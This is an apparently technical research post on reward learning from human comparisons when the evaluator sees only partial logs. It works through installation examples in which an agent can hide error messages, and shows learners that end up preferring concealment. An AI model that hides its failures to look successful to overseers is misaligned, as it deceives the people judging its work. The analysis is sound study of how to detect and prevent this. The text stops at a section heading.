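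Changing the return function along this second direction can also change which option looks best. With the same numbers as before and p_H = ½, hiding looks best when u is above 2. At u = 2.4, a hidden failure after installing the drivers has a return of −3.8, compared with −4 for a visible failure, and hiding is worth 3.6. When u is below −5, quitting looks best. At u = −6, quitting after the drivers is worth 4, while the ordinary command is still worth 3.5. The same choices are therefore compatible with return functions that favor installing openly, hiding errors or quitting.

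If the two suspicions differ, the learner can divide by the difference to find R(L_H), and only the trade between W and W_H remains. Suppose p_H = 0.5 and p'_H = 0.4. The person expects −2 after the log with only the drivers and −2.4 after the empty log, a difference of 0.4. Since R(I) = 1, the learner computes

R(L_H) = (0.4 − 1)/(0.5 − 0.4) = −6,

which is correct for r = 1. The division also multiplies any error in the measured difference by 10.

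Lang and colleagues assume equal suspicion to keep the algebra manageable. They say the agent's behaviour is not fundamentally different in the general case, but they say this while analysing a learner that ignores the person's limited view. For a learner that knows B, the assumption matters because it removes the only information about how bad a hidden failure is. The assumption may also be unrealistic, since a person could reasonably think that an agent is more likely to try CUDA when it has just installed the drivers than when it seems to have done nothing.

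### Case B: an agent whose success is silent

In the second problem, the agent installs Python and then NumPy. Installing Python leads to I. Installing NumPy successfully with default settings leads to W and produces no log message, because the installer logs only errors. With the "--verbose" option, a success leads to W_V and fills the log with details the person would prefer not to see. A failure leads to L and is always visible. Trying to install NumPy before Python always fails.

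The paper's formulas for this case correspond to rewards of 5 for W, 5 − r for W_V and −1 for L, with r above zero. The reward of I doesn't affect what the agent should do once Python is installed, and the calculations here set it to 1. Let p_D be the probability the person gives to a silent success when the log reports only Python. With r = 1 and p_D = ½:

| What the log reports | Possible trajectories | Returns | Expected return |
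|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | STTT | 0 | 0 |
| failure | SLTT | −1 | −1 |
| Python | SITT, SIWT | 1, 6 | 3.5 |
| Python, failure | SILT | 0 | 0 |
| Python, verbose success | SIW_VT | 5 | 5 |

The kernel of B has dimension 1. To stay in it, any increase in the return of SITT needs a compensating decrease in the return of SIWT, with the other four returns unchanged. In case A, a similar trade between the two kinds of success was possible. To see whether it is possible here, suppose that a reward function R' produces a change G' in the kernel. G' must be zero on the trajectories that the person can recognise, which gives, among others, these three equations:

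R'(S) + 3R'(T) = 0 (from STTT)

R'(S) + R'(L) + 2R'(T) = 0 (from SLTT)

R'(S) + R'(I) + R'(L) + R'(T) = 0 (from SILT)

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives R'(I) = R'(T). The return of SITT therefore changes by R'(S) + R'(I) + 2R'(T) = R'(S) + 3R'(T), which is zero by the first equation. For the log that reports only Python, the average of the changes to the returns of SITT and SIWT must also be zero, so the return of SIWT can't change either, as long as p_D is above zero. The ambiguity is zero, and comparisons identify G up to a constant.

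A learner can use the same argument to compute the hidden returns. The rewards of the states imply that

G(SITT) = G(STTT) + G(SILT) − G(SLTT).

The last two terms compare a NumPy failure after installing Python with one before it, and their difference is how much the person values having Python. Adding that to the return of quitting at once gives the return of installing Python and then quitting, 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. The person expects a return of 3.5 when the log shows only Python, so 3.5 = ½ · 1 + ½ · G(SIWT), and the silent success has a return of 6. If installing NumPy succeeds half the time, the default settings have an expected return of ½ · 6 + ½ · 0 = 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose option and 1 for quitting, so the learner correctly recommends the default settings.

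The result also holds with discounting. For γ between 0 and 1, the relation becomes G(SITT) = G(SILT) + γ(G(STTT) − G(SLTT)), and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The relation also holds in case A, but the learner can't use it as easily. An empty log may come from a hidden failure, so the learner doesn't know the return of STTT. If the person never suspected a hidden failure behind an empty log, p'_H would be zero and the learner would know that return. The relation would then give the return of SITT, and the learner could get the return of SIL_HT from the average.

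### What the identification in case B depends on

We can test the result with three changes to the problem that are not in the paper. First, suppose the NumPy installer can't start without Python, so SLTT can't happen. Only five trajectories are left, and in the order STTT, SITT, SILT, SIWT, SIW_VT, each one visits a state that the earlier ones didn't. A reward function can therefore give these trajectories any five returns, so the ambiguity is the whole kernel of B.

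With p_D = ½, the comparisons are now consistent with returns of 1 + t for SITT and 6 − t for SIWT, for any t. Quitting is worth 1 + t and the default settings 3 − ½t, while the verbose option is still worth 2.5. The default settings are best when t is below 1, the verbose option when t is between 1 and 1.5, and quitting when t is above 1.5. Removing STTT or SILT instead would also make the ambiguity nonzero, because the relation depends on all three.

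No competent agent would try to install NumPy before Python, but without comparisons that include this mistake, the learner can't tell whether a competent agent should install NumPy at all. The theorem assumes that the person compares every log that can occur. If developers collected judgements only on an agent that had already learned to install Python first, the learner would be in the same position as if SLTT were impossible.

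Second, suppose that rewards depend on transitions instead of states. Each of the six trajectories contains a transition that no other trajectory contains, such as the step from I to T in SITT, so reward functions can again produce any returns, and the ambiguity has dimension 1. The relation fails because quitting after installing Python can now have a different reward from quitting at once.

A person could easily have such a preference. Suppose they dislike it when the agent stops halfway, so the transition from I to T lowers the return by 2. The true return of SITT is then −1, and the person expects ½ · (−1) + ½ · 6 = 2.5 after the log that reports only Python. A learner that assumes rewards on states still computes a return of 1 for SITT, because the three logs it uses haven't changed. It then infers 2 · 2.5 − 1 = 4 for the silent success, although the true return is 6. It values the default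 settings at 2 and the verbose option at 2.5, so it recommends the verbose option, which clutters the log. The true values are still 3 and 2.5, so the default settings are better.

As in the server example, the learner can't detect the mistake, because with the rewards of S and T set to zero, its four unknown rewards can fit any four differences between the logs. In case B, the comparisons identify the return function only if we also assume that the person's values depend on states.

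The same is true in case A. If rewards attach to transitions, the ambiguity is the whole kernel of B, which has dimension 3. If rewards attach to states, the dimension falls to 2, or to 1 if the person's suspicions differ. In that last case, an engineer could remove the remaining dimension by also assuming that W and W_H have the same reward. This assumption seems sensible, since CUDA works equally well in both states, and it happens to be true in this example, but it is the engineer's judgement about what the person values, and the comparisons can't confirm it.

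The third change concerns the person's beliefs. Suppose they are certain that a log showing only Python means the agent quit, so p_D = 0. They then give SIWT zero probability, so its return doesn't enter any of their expectations. W occurs in no other trajectory, so its reward could be anything. If they are instead certain that the agent succeeded silently, so p_D = 1, the return function is still identified, because the learner can infer the return of SIWT directly from the person's choices and calculate the return of SITT from the relation.

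When p_D is small but positive, the comparisons identify G, but the learner has to divide by p_D to find the return of the silent success. At p_D = 0.1, underestimating the expected return of the Python log by 0.1 lowers the inferred return of SIWT by 1. This reduces the value of the default settings from 3 to 2.5 and eliminates their advantage over the verbose option.

### Training a learner on both cases

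Lang and colleagues used these two problems to test a learner that accounts for the person's limited view. They simulated the person, so they could give the learner the correct belief matrix and the exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of choices. In case A, the eight trajectories form 28 pairs. The learner started with a reward for each state and adjusted these rewards by logistic regression, with 113,400 updates in total. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, then computed the best policy for the learned rewards.

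For comparison, they trained a naive learner, which used the usual RLHF method and treated the choices as if the person had seen everything. They set r = 1 throughout and varied the probability of success and the person's beliefs. Every learned policy installed the drivers or Python first. The policies differed in what the agent did next:

| Setting | Naive learner | Learner that knows B | Best action |
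|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | hide errors | hide errors | ordinary command |
| A: p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | ordinary command | quit | quit |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | quit | default settings | default settings |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | verbose option | default settings | default settings |

The naive learner chose a suboptimal action in all four settings, while the learner that knew B chose the best action in three of them. The theorem predicts both successes in case B, because the ambiguity there is zero.

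In case A, the ambiguity is nonzero in both settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first setting to it. In the second, the learner found the best action anyway, and they write, "we consider this to be luck". They trained each learner ten times and got the same policy every time, so the luck didn't come from random variation between runs.

The starting point of training may explain both results. When several reward functions fit the choices equally well, plain gradient descent that starts with all rewards at zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares. We can calculate this reward function for case A if we assume that p_W = ½ and that the person is equally suspicious of both ambiguous logs. (This calculation is not in the paper. Lang and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that needn't end at exactly the same point.)

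In the first setting, the result corresponds to u = 3.76 along the second direction of the ambiguity. A hidden failure after installing the drivers then has a return of −3.12, compared with −4 for a visible one. Hiding is worth 3.94 and the ordinary command 3.5, so the learner should hide errors, as it did in the experiment. In the second setting, u is −1.16. Quitting is worth 2.05, the ordinary command −2.5 and hiding −3.50, so the learner should quit, and it did.

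It also takes larger reward errors to change which action looks best in the second setting. Quitting beats the ordinary command by 3.5 in the true returns, and because CUDA installs only one time in ten, errors in the rewards of W and W_H have little effect on the values of the two commands. With p_W = ½, quitting would still look best unless the learner moved these two rewards by at least 35 in opposite directions. In the first setting, a shift of just over 0.5 is enough to make hiding look best.

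## How the observation model decides the answer

In both installation problems, a given run of the agent always produced the same log. In other cases, the same run can lead to different observations, since a person may miss a line while skimming or check a random sample of the agent's files. Lang and colleagues put the observation probabilities into a matrix O, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each observation sequence. B describes what the person concludes from what they see. If the person reasons by Bayes' rule, whether B is injective depends largely on O.

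### When several trajectories look the same

If each trajectory determines its observation sequence, and at least two trajectories produce the same one, then B can't be injective. Lang and colleagues prove this by counting. Every observation sequence comes from at least one trajectory, and at least one sequence comes from two or more, so B has fewer rows than columns. The proof doesn't depend on the person's beliefs, so better reasoning on their part can't make B injective.

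The same count gives the dimension of ker B if the person only believes in trajectories that fit what they saw. For each observation sequence, a change in ker B has to average to zero over the trajectories that produce that sequence. If k trajectories produce it, the changes to k − 1 of their returns can be chosen freely. Adding up k − 1 over all observation sequences gives the number of trajectories minus the number of observation sequences, which is 8 − 5 = 3 in case A and 6 − 5 = 1 in case B.

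Identification then has to come from the reward structure, as it did in case B and as it does in the example from Lang and colleagues in which two states look alike but lead to different delays. The agent starts in state s and sometimes moves to s′ or s″. Suppose it enters each equally often, and at every step returns from s′ with probability 1 − p and from s″ with probability p. A person who knows this and sees the agent away for one step gives s′ a probability of 1 − p. If the agent is away for two steps, they give s′ and s″ ½ each, because staying for one step and then returning has probability p(1 − p) in both states.

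Let R′ be a change to the reward function that leaves every expected return the same. An episode spent entirely in s shows that R′(s) = 0. The two kinds of absence then give

(1 − p)R′(s′) + pR′(s″) = 0 and R′(s′) + R′(s″) = 0.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − 2p)R′(s′) = 0. Unless p = ½, R′ must be zero, so comparisons identify even the reward function up to a constant. At p = ½, both absences leave the person with the same belief, so the second equation repeats the first. This also relies on the assumption that rewards attach to states, so that s′ has the same reward on both steps.

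### Why noise can help

In the gamble example, y and z looked identical, so no number of comparisons could show whether the safe action was better. In a variant that is not in the paper, the person gets a weak hint. After y they see o₂ 55 percent of the time and a new observation, o₃, otherwise. After z the percentages are reversed. If they think y and z equally likely beforehand, they expect a return of 0.55 · 1.386 = 0.762 after o₂ and 0.45 · 1.386 = 0.624 after o₃, so they pick o₂ over o₃ in 53.5 percent of comparisons. A learner that knows B can multiply the log-odds of 0.139 by 10 to recover the missing difference, G(y) − G(z) = 1.386.

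Observations that only weakly distinguish y from z are therefore enough for identification, though they may not be enough in practice. Even if the learner already knew how G(x) compares with the average of G(y) and G(z), it would need about 44,000 comparisons of o₂ with o₃ to estimate that the safe action is better by two standard errors.

The general result follows from writing Bayes' rule with matrices. The probability of a trajectory after an observation sequence is the observation probability times the prior probability of the trajectory, divided by the overall probability of the observation sequence. Hence

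B = D_o⁻¹ · Oᵀ · D_s,

where Oᵀ is O with rows and columns exchanged, D_s has the prior probabilities of the trajectories on its diagonal, and D_o has those of the observation sequences. If the prior gives every possible trajectory a positive probability, both diagonal matrices are invertible, so B and O have the same rank. Lang and colleagues prove the case with as many observation sequences as trajectories. For a Bayesian person with such a prior, B is then injective exactly when O is.

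The equality of ranks is slightly more general than their statement because it doesn't require O to be square. B is injective whenever the rows of O are linearly independent, even if there are more observation sequences than state sequences.

The person's prior does not affect this, as long as it excludes nothing, because the kernel of B is zero when the rows of O are independent. In the server example with an alert, B had a nonzero kernel, and the person's belief determined whether that kernel shared a nonzero vector with im Γ. A belief of exactly ⅔ prevented identification, and any other belief allowed it.

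If the noise at each step depends only on the current state, an engineer can check the small matrix P_O(o | s), which has one row per state, instead of building O for whole trajectories. If the rows of the small matrix are linearly independent, so are the rows of O. This shortcut isn't in the paper either. It works because each row of O is a product of rows from the small matrix, one for each step, and these products stay independent, even after we delete the rows of impossible trajectories. With ten states, the check involves ten rows instead of possibly 10²¹.

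### A channel that flips

The cost of noise is easiest to see with two trajectories, a and b, each consisting of one state. The person sees o_a or o_b, and with probability ε they see the wrong one. Lang and colleagues work through ε = ⅓. For any ε, an even prior gives

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| o_a | 1 − ε | ε |
| o_b | ε | 1 − ε |

as the belief matrix. Subtracting the second expected return from the first gives

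(B·G)(o_a) − (B·G)(o_b) = (1 − 2ε)(G(a) − G(b)).

In the paper's example, the returns are −1 for a and 2 for b, and the person expects 0 after o_a and 1 after o_b. The returns differ by 3 but the person's expectations differ by only 1, so the learner multiplies that difference by 3 to recover the original.

At ε = 0.4 the difference shrinks to a fifth, so the learner multiplies its estimate of the log-odds by five, which also multiplies any error in that estimate by five. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the learner needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy as it would with a person who saw everything.

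The figure of 25 is for small differences in return and counts only comparisons in which the person sees o_a against o_b. If developers draw a against b and show the person whatever the channel produces, 48 percent of the comparisons show the same observation twice and are useless. With β = 1, the usual large-sample formula for the standard error gives these ratios:

| G(b) − G(a) | Comparisons of o_a with o_b, relative to a full view | Pairs of a and b drawn, relative to a full view |
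|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 25 | 48 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In the last row, noise makes each answer more informative because it brings the choice probability closer to one half. When returns differ by 7, a person who sees everything picks the worse trajectory about once in 1,100 comparisons, so the learner can infer very little about the size of the gap from most of their answers. This depends on the Boltzmann formula holding far into its tails, which I wouldn't count on with real people.

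At ε = ½, every entry of B is ½. The person expects the same return whatever they see and chooses at random, so the learner can't recover the difference however much data it has. Above ½, the channel becomes useful again, because a person who knows that the labels are usually wrong can reverse them.

An uneven prior never prevents identification here, but it can greatly amplify errors. If ε = 0.4 and the person's prior probability for a is 0.9, their posterior probability for a is 0.931 after o_a and 0.857 after o_b. The difference in return shrinks to 0.074 of its true size, so errors grow by a factor of 13.5, compared with 5 under an even prior.

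When an episode has several steps, the reward structure matters again, even though B is injective. The following calculation is not in the papers. Suppose an episode has four steps, each independently good or bad with equal probability, and each passes through a separate flip channel with ε = 0.4. If the return is a discounted sum of rewards, the effect of each step is multiplied by 0.2, as before. If the person instead values only episodes in which all four steps are good, the part of the return that depends on all four steps jointly is multiplied by 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so recovering it multiplies errors by 625. A learner that can rule out such returns doesn't have to estimate this part.

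### Telling trajectories apart isn't enough

It would be natural to expect O to have independent rows whenever its rows are all different. The person could then tell any trajectory from any other if they saw enough independent observations of it. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three one-state trajectories:

| | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
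| c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

No two rows are equal, but the third is the average of the first two. So with an even prior, the person gives c a probability of ⅓ after o₁, o₂ or o₃, and the observation only changes how they divide the other ⅔ between a and b. The kernel of B consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −2), and im Γ contains all of them because each trajectory has its own state.

For instance, the returns (4, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 4) both lead the person to expect a return of 2.22 after o₁, 1.78 after o₂ and 2 after o₃. Trajectory a is best under the first return function and trajectory c is best under the second, but the learner cannot tell which function is right from comparisons of single observations.

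The same kind of matrix appears in research on agents that must themselves learn from partial observations. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that the rows for the states are linearly independent exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. The counterexample fails this condition because an even mixture of a and b produces the same distribution as c. For learning from finite data, the paper uses a stronger condition, a lower bound on the smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales a vector's length. For the flip channel, this value is |1 − 2ε|.

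Two independent looks would let the learner distinguish the two return functions in the counterexample, provided the person has both before judging. (This calculation isn't in the papers.) After seeing o₁ twice, the person gives c a probability of 9/29 = 0.31, and after o₁ and o₂ they give it 9/25 = 0.36. With β = 1, they prefer the first pair of looks to the second with probability 0.64 if the returns are (4, 2, 0), and 0.57 if they are (2, 0, 4). Asking for a separate judgement after each look wouldn't help, because every judgement would still rest on a belief of ⅓ in c.

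Two looks are not always enough. For every k ≥ 2, *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) constructs problems with two possible observations and k + 2 states in which the matrix lacks full rank with k looks but has it with k + 1.

### When the learner doesn't know what the person saw

So far the learner has known which observation sequences the person compared. That is reasonable if the person reads a log that the software also stores. It's less reasonable if they watch a robot across a room, or skim the log and skip some of it. The learner may then know only the two trajectories and the observation probabilities. For trajectories x and y, the choice frequencies it sees converge to an average over everything the person might have seen:

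P(x ≻ y) = Σ P(o | x) · P(o′ | y) · P(o ≻ o′), summed over all o and o′.

The matrix O⊗O, the Kronecker product of O with itself, does this averaging. It has a row for each pair of trajectories and a column for each pair of observation sequences, and its entries are the products P(o | x) · P(o′ | y). Lang and colleagues show that O⊗O is injective exactly when O is. If O is injective, the learner can undo the averaging for one member of the pair at a time and recover the choice probabilities for the observations. The earlier theorem then applies, so the learner can identify G up to a constant if the ambiguity is zero.

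Deterministic observations cause no difficulty, because O is then always injective and the learner can work out from the trajectory what the person saw. For noisy observations, Lang and colleagues conclude that the comparisons identify G, even though the learner never finds out what the person saw, if O is square and injective and the person is Bayesian with a prior that excludes no trajectory.

In the flip channel, the averaging gives

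P(a ≻ b) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P(o_a ≻ o_b) − ½).

With ε = ⅓ and returns of −1 and 2, P(o_a ≻ o_b) is 1/(1 + e) = 0.269, but the learner sees 0.423. To recover the difference in returns, it has to undo the averaging, take the log-odds, which gives −1, and then multiply by 3. If it took the log-odds of 0.423 directly, it would get −0.31 and infer a difference of 0.93 instead of 3.

The noise now reduces the signal twice, once in the person's belief and once in the averaging. At ε = 0.4, a small difference in return shrinks to 0.2² = 0.04 of its size, so the learner needs about 625 times as many pairs as with a full view. If it knows what the person saw, it needs 48 times as many as with a full view. Storing the observations alongside the choices would therefore reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of 13.

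An injective O is sufficient but not necessary. O can't be injective if there are more observation sequences than trajectories, which easily happens with random noise at every step, since the person may see a sequence that no trajectory contains. Lang and colleagues therefore also allow a weaker condition, that O⊗O never sends two different sets of choice probabilities to the same averages, counting only sets that some return function could produce. Suppose trajectory x produces a log with either an odd or an even timestamp, y produces a single log, and the person ignores timestamps. O has three columns and two rows, so it isn't injective. But the person's choices are the same for both timestamps, so averaging over the timestamps loses no information.

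### Completeness in econometrics

Economists reached the same condition from a different problem. Suppose they want to know how earnings y depend on schooling x, while unrecorded causes such as ability affect both. An instrument z is a variable that is related to schooling but tells us nothing, on average, about the other causes. The model is y = g(x) + e, where e has mean zero for every value of z. Averaging both sides for a fixed z gives

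E[y | z] = E[g(x) | z].

The unknown function g corresponds to the return function, x to the trajectory, z to the observation sequence, and the average on the left to the observation return B·G. In *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models*, Newey and Powell (2003) equate identification of g with completeness, which means that no function of x other than zero averages to zero for every z. If x and z take finitely many values, completeness requires the matrix of probabilities P(x | z) to have rank J, where J is the number of values of x, so z needs at least J values too (Newey, 2013, *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation*). Completeness is therefore the condition that B is injective.

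The parallel isn't perfect. An economist can estimate P(x | z) from data on x and z, but B describes what a person thinks, which records of trajectories and observations don't contain. Comparisons also give expected returns only up to a constant, whereas the economist measures E[y | z] itself.

The econometric results are useful because they cover continuous variables, while Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes finitely many states. If the state is continuous and the person can only see finitely many different things, B can't be injective. *Iterative Estimation of Nonparametric Regressions with Continuous Endogenous Variables and Discrete Instruments* (2019) states this for instruments. For example, B isn't injective if the person only ever sees "pass" or "fail", however accurate the test. If the state and the observation are jointly normal vectors, completeness reduces to a rank condition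 on their covariances, which requires the observation to have at least as many dimensions as the state. Andrews lists further conditions from the literature, including some for location families. Here, a location family means that the person's belief keeps the same shape after every observation and only shifts.

Even with completeness, averaging over continuous states can shrink parts of the return function by arbitrarily large factors, which can't happen with finite states. Newey takes x and z to be standard normal with correlation ρ and writes g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under this distribution. Averaging over x for a given z multiplies the polynomial of degree k by ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.5, the linear part of a return function shrinks by half and the fifth-degree part by a factor of 32. If a person doesn't mind how full the agent leaves a disk until it overflows,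 their return function has a sharp edge, and the high-degree terms that describe the edge almost vanish from their expected returns.

With finitely many trajectories and an injective B, errors can grow by at most a fixed factor. For the one-step flip channel with an even prior and ε below ½, that factor is 1/(1 − 2ε). Here the factors 1/ρ, 1/ρ², 1/ρ³, … have no upper limit. Exact choice probabilities would still determine G, but an arbitrarily small error in them could cause a very large error in G. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. The usual remedy is to limit the number of terms or penalise complicated functions, which stabilises the estimate but introduces some bias. Newey uses two studies to show how much the difficulty can vary. In a study of the returns to schooling, the instrument, quarter of birth, explained 0.133 percent of the variation in schooling. His formula then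 predicts a variance for the quadratic coefficient about 750 times that of the linear one. In a study of how household spending patterns change with total expenditure, the instrument, income, explained about 25 percent of the variation in expenditure, and the ratio was about four.

Newey also notes that completeness is generic, meaning that if it holds for one conditional distribution, it holds for most. In the finite case, most matrices have full rank when z has at least as many values as x. The three-trajectory counterexample is an exception, and changing c's row slightly, to (0.365, 0.365, 0.27), makes B injective. I don't find this very reassuring, because after the change the person's probability for c still varies only between 0.327 and 0.351. If a and b have a return of 1 and c has a return of −2, the log-odds of o₁ over o₃ are just 0.07.

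With continuous variables and no restriction on g, it is impossible to tell from data whether completeness holds, because no sample can distinguish an averaging operator that sends some nonzero function to zero from one that only shrinks functions arbitrarily close to zero. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) also describes completeness as generally untestable without additional restrictions. A learner that has to estimate B from data would have the same problem, but one that already knows B can calculate whether it is injective.

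Restricting the return function removes most of these difficulties. *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (2025) describes completeness as the limit of weaker conditions, each for a limited class of functions, as the class grows to include all functions. Requiring B to be injective on im Γ is one of these weaker conditions. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known functions of the state, one of them constant, then im Γ has at most ten dimensions even when the state is continuous. Ten suitable observation sequences can be enough to identify G, and the smallest singular value of B on im Γ is then positive, and an engineer can calculate it.

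## How the answer changes with the kind of feedback

So far the person has always compared two episodes, but developers also collect numerical ratings, rankings, demonstrations and orders to stop. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) summarises a framework called reward-rational choice, which treats each of these as a noisy choice from a set of options, some of which are implicit. For example, a person who presses a stop button has chosen stopping over letting the agent continue. All these choices depend on the same return function, so a learner might still get from another format what it can't get from comparisons.

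### Ordering the sources of feedback

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of feedback as a function that maps each reward function to the data the source would produce in unlimited quantity. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and a learner can find out only which group contains the true reward function. One source is at least as informative as another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other source's groups. Whether a source is sufficient depends on what developers want to do with the reward function. For example, a source is sufficient for finding an optimal policy if all the reward functions in each of its groups have the same optimal policies.

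If a learner can calculate one source's data from another's, the first source can't be more informative than the second. For instance, a learner can calculate a noiseless ranking from noisy comparisons, because the person picks the better trajectory more than half the time. Other pairs of sources can't be ordered by informativeness, because each distinguishes some reward functions that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

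The table gives their results for a person who sees everything, when rewards are assigned to transitions. It omits the rewards on transitions that a source never covers, because the source can't reveal them.

| Feedback | Changes to the reward function that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| exact return of each trajectory | potential shaping with zero potential at every starting state |
| noisy comparisons of trajectories | potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
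| preferences between lotteries | the same shaping, and positive scaling |
| noiseless ranking of trajectories | at least the changes listed for lotteries, and more in some environments |
| noisy comparisons of fragments | none |
| noiseless ranking of fragments | positive scaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| noisy demonstrations | any potential shaping, and redistribution between possible next states |
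| optimal demonstrations | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |

A lottery gives each of several trajectories a stated probability, and a person with consistent preferences ranks lotteries by their average return. A fragment is a stretch of a trajectory of any length, including zero. Comparisons of fragments reveal the rewards of individual transitions, because the person can compare a single transition with the empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of choosing the transition, divided by β, equal its reward.

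For noiseless rankings of fragments, the ambiguity depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only the scale is unknown. If the environment has one positive reward followed by zeros forever, rankings show only that the reward is positive.

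Redistribution means raising the reward for one possible result of an action and lowering it for another, so that the average stays the same. For a demonstrator with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the safe action over the gamble are G(y) − ½G(x) − ½G(z) = 0.144. Raising G(x) by 1 and lowering G(z) by 1 doesn't affect these log-odds, so demonstrations can't reveal the change.

Skalse and colleagues write in an appendix that redistribution disappears when rewards can't depend on the next state, and that noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons then have the same ambiguity. I think this is wrong when actions can have random outcomes, and the gamble is a counterexample. Its rewards are assigned to states, yet the learner can still raise the reward of the end state of x and lower that of z without changing how the demonstrator acts. If every action has only one possible outcome, the claim holds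 up to a constant for each starting state.

Most of the sources in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The exceptions are the noiseless rankings, as the gamble showed.

### What each format reveals about expected returns

When part of the trajectory is hidden, the person can only rate, compare or rank what they expect after each observation sequence. The data then depend on B·G instead of G:

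| Feedback on observation sequences | What unlimited data reveal |
|---|---|
| numerical ratings | B·G, including its constant |
| noisy comparisons with known β | B·G up to a constant |
| preferences between lotteries | B·G up to a constant and a positive scale factor |
| noiseless ranking | the order of the entries of B·G |

The first row assumes that the person reports the expected return, perhaps with errors that average to zero. Real rating scales are coarser; *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, uses whole numbers from 1 to 10. In the gamble, the person expects 2.485 after o₁ and 0.693 after o₂. If they always round to the nearest whole number, they give ratings of 2 and 1, and the learner knows only that the difference is between 0 and 2. If the person's judgement also varies from day to day in a way the learner can model, the learner can work out the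 exact expected return from how often each rating appears, much as noise helps with comparisons.

Rankings can fail to identify a return function that noisy comparisons identify. In installation case B, the person expects a return of 5 after the log with a verbose success, 3.5 after the one with only Python, 0 after two others and −1 after the one with only a failure. Suppose the rewards of both kinds of NumPy success were 0.5 and the other rewards stayed the same. (This calculation is not in the papers.) The expected returns would be 1.5, 1.25, 0, 0 and −1, which are in the same order. Quitting after installing Python would be worth 1, more than the 0.75 from either way of installing NumPy, whereas under the true returns installing NumPy with the default settings is best. Noisy comparisons distinguish the two return functions because the ambiguity in case B is zero.

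### Why changing the format isn't enough

If feedback depends on the return function G only through B·G, it cannot shrink the ambiguity, whatever its format. As in the proof for comparisons, adding an element of the ambiguity to G leaves B·G, and therefore the feedback, unchanged. This also follows directly from Skalse and colleagues' rule about calculated data, since the learner could have calculated the feedback from B·G.

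The proof covers noisy and noiseless answers, rankings of a hundred logs at once, and questions the learner chooses based on earlier answers. In the gamble, the returns (2.485, 0.693 + t, 0.693 − t) fit all of these kinds of feedback for every t.

A question about the spread of possible returns isn't covered, because the answer depends on more than an average. If the developers ask how low the return could be after o₂ and the person answers 0, the learner can combine this with the average of 0.693 to infer that one of y and z has a return of 1.386 and the other 0, but not which is which. The person gives y and z equal probability, so swapping their returns leaves the whole distribution of possible returns unchanged, and even knowing that distribution wouldn't tell the learner whether the safe action is better.

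Asking more often doesn't help either, if the person reasons by Bayes' rule and each question is about the return of the whole episode. The return they expect halfway through is a weighted average of the returns they would expect after each possible continuation. Asking for it therefore adds a row to B that is a weighted sum of existing rows, which leaves the kernel the same.

### Adding rows that do help

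To shrink the ambiguity, developers need to change what the person believes when judging. The calculations here are not in the papers. In the gamble, suppose the developers show the person the hidden file once, so the person knows the trajectory was y. This adds the row (0, 1, 0) to B. The person prefers o₁ to this fully visible y with probability 0.75, which implies a difference of 1.099, so G(y) = 2.485 − 1.099 = 1.386. The average after o₂ then gives G(z) = 0.

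If the ambiguity has dimension d, it's enough to show the person d well-chosen trajectories in full, provided they also compare each one with an ordinary log so that the new judgements share a constant with the old ones. A matrix whose columns are d independent elements of the ambiguity, with one row per trajectory, has rank d. It therefore has d independent rows, and any element of the ambiguity that is zero on those d trajectories is zero everywhere. In case A with equal suspicion, d is 2, and showing one success with hiding switched on and one hidden failure is enough.

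Developers who don't know which trajectories matter can show evaluators a random sample in full. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing labor-intensive evaluations based on full observations with easier ones based on partial observations. With unlimited data, any positive rate of random checks is enough, because every trajectory that keeps occurring eventually appears in full. At a rate of 1 percent, though, a failure that happens once in a thousand episodes appears in full only once in 100,000 episodes.

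Judgements of fragments can also help. In case A, every episode starts in S and ends in T. If a person compares each of these states alone with an empty fragment, the learner can infer that both rewards are 0. It can then calculate the return of quitting at once as R(S) + 3R(T) = 0. With r = 1 and a suspicion of ½, the person expects a return of −3 after an empty log, so the hidden failure behind it must have a return of −6. This removes the trade between hidden failures and quitting, but not the trade between the two kinds of success, because W and W_H produce the same message however short the fragment is. In practice, a person may judge a fragment by what they expect to happen next, and the learner would then need a different choice model.

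*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a format in which an expert compares two agents by looking at a data set from each. If the expert knows exactly how each agent behaves and how the environment works, averaging the expert's beliefs over all the logs an agent could produce gives the true probabilities of its trajectories. Comparing an agent that always plays safe with one that always gambles would then give log-odds of 0.144, the quantity the learner needs. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic for a person to know the policy this precisely, and a person who did wouldn't need to see the logs.

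### Evaluators with different beliefs

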